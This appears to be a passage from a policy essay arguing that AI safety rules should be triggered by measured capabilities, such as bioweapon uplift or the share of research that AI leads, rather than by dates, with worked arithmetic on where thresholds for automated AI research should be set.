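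A date suits a commercial licence because both sides can plan around it. It is much less useful for safety, since a rule that takes effect in 2032 does nothing about a dangerous model in 2027. Safety rules have to depend on what AI can do, and developers have been tying theirs to specific abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards and tightened security for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic did not need to decide whether the model was AGI, or even be sure it was dangerous.

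A trigger's threshold matters as much as the ability it measures. A rule triggered by complete success on AISI's hardest simulated network would have gone from irrelevant to overdue within one generation of models. The rule would have taken effect earlier if partial success had been enough to trigger it.

Automated AI research is the hardest ability to write a rule for, and probably the most important, because it affects how soon all the others arrive. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework set one of its most serious thresholds at AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. This is easier to check than AGI, but a company could be sure the threshold had been met only after several months of very fast progress.

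The share of research that AI leads would give earlier warning. Anthropic estimates that its own share rose by 25 percentage points in six months. If it kept rising at that rate, a rule triggered at 75% would leave less than five months before the share reached 95%. In that time, the maximum speed-up from automation alone would rise from 4 times to 20 times. Legislators who want time to react should therefore set the trigger well below 75%.

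A company could also stay under such a limit by having an employee formally approve each step of work that AI actually led. Evaluators inside the company could see whether that employee ever changed anything.
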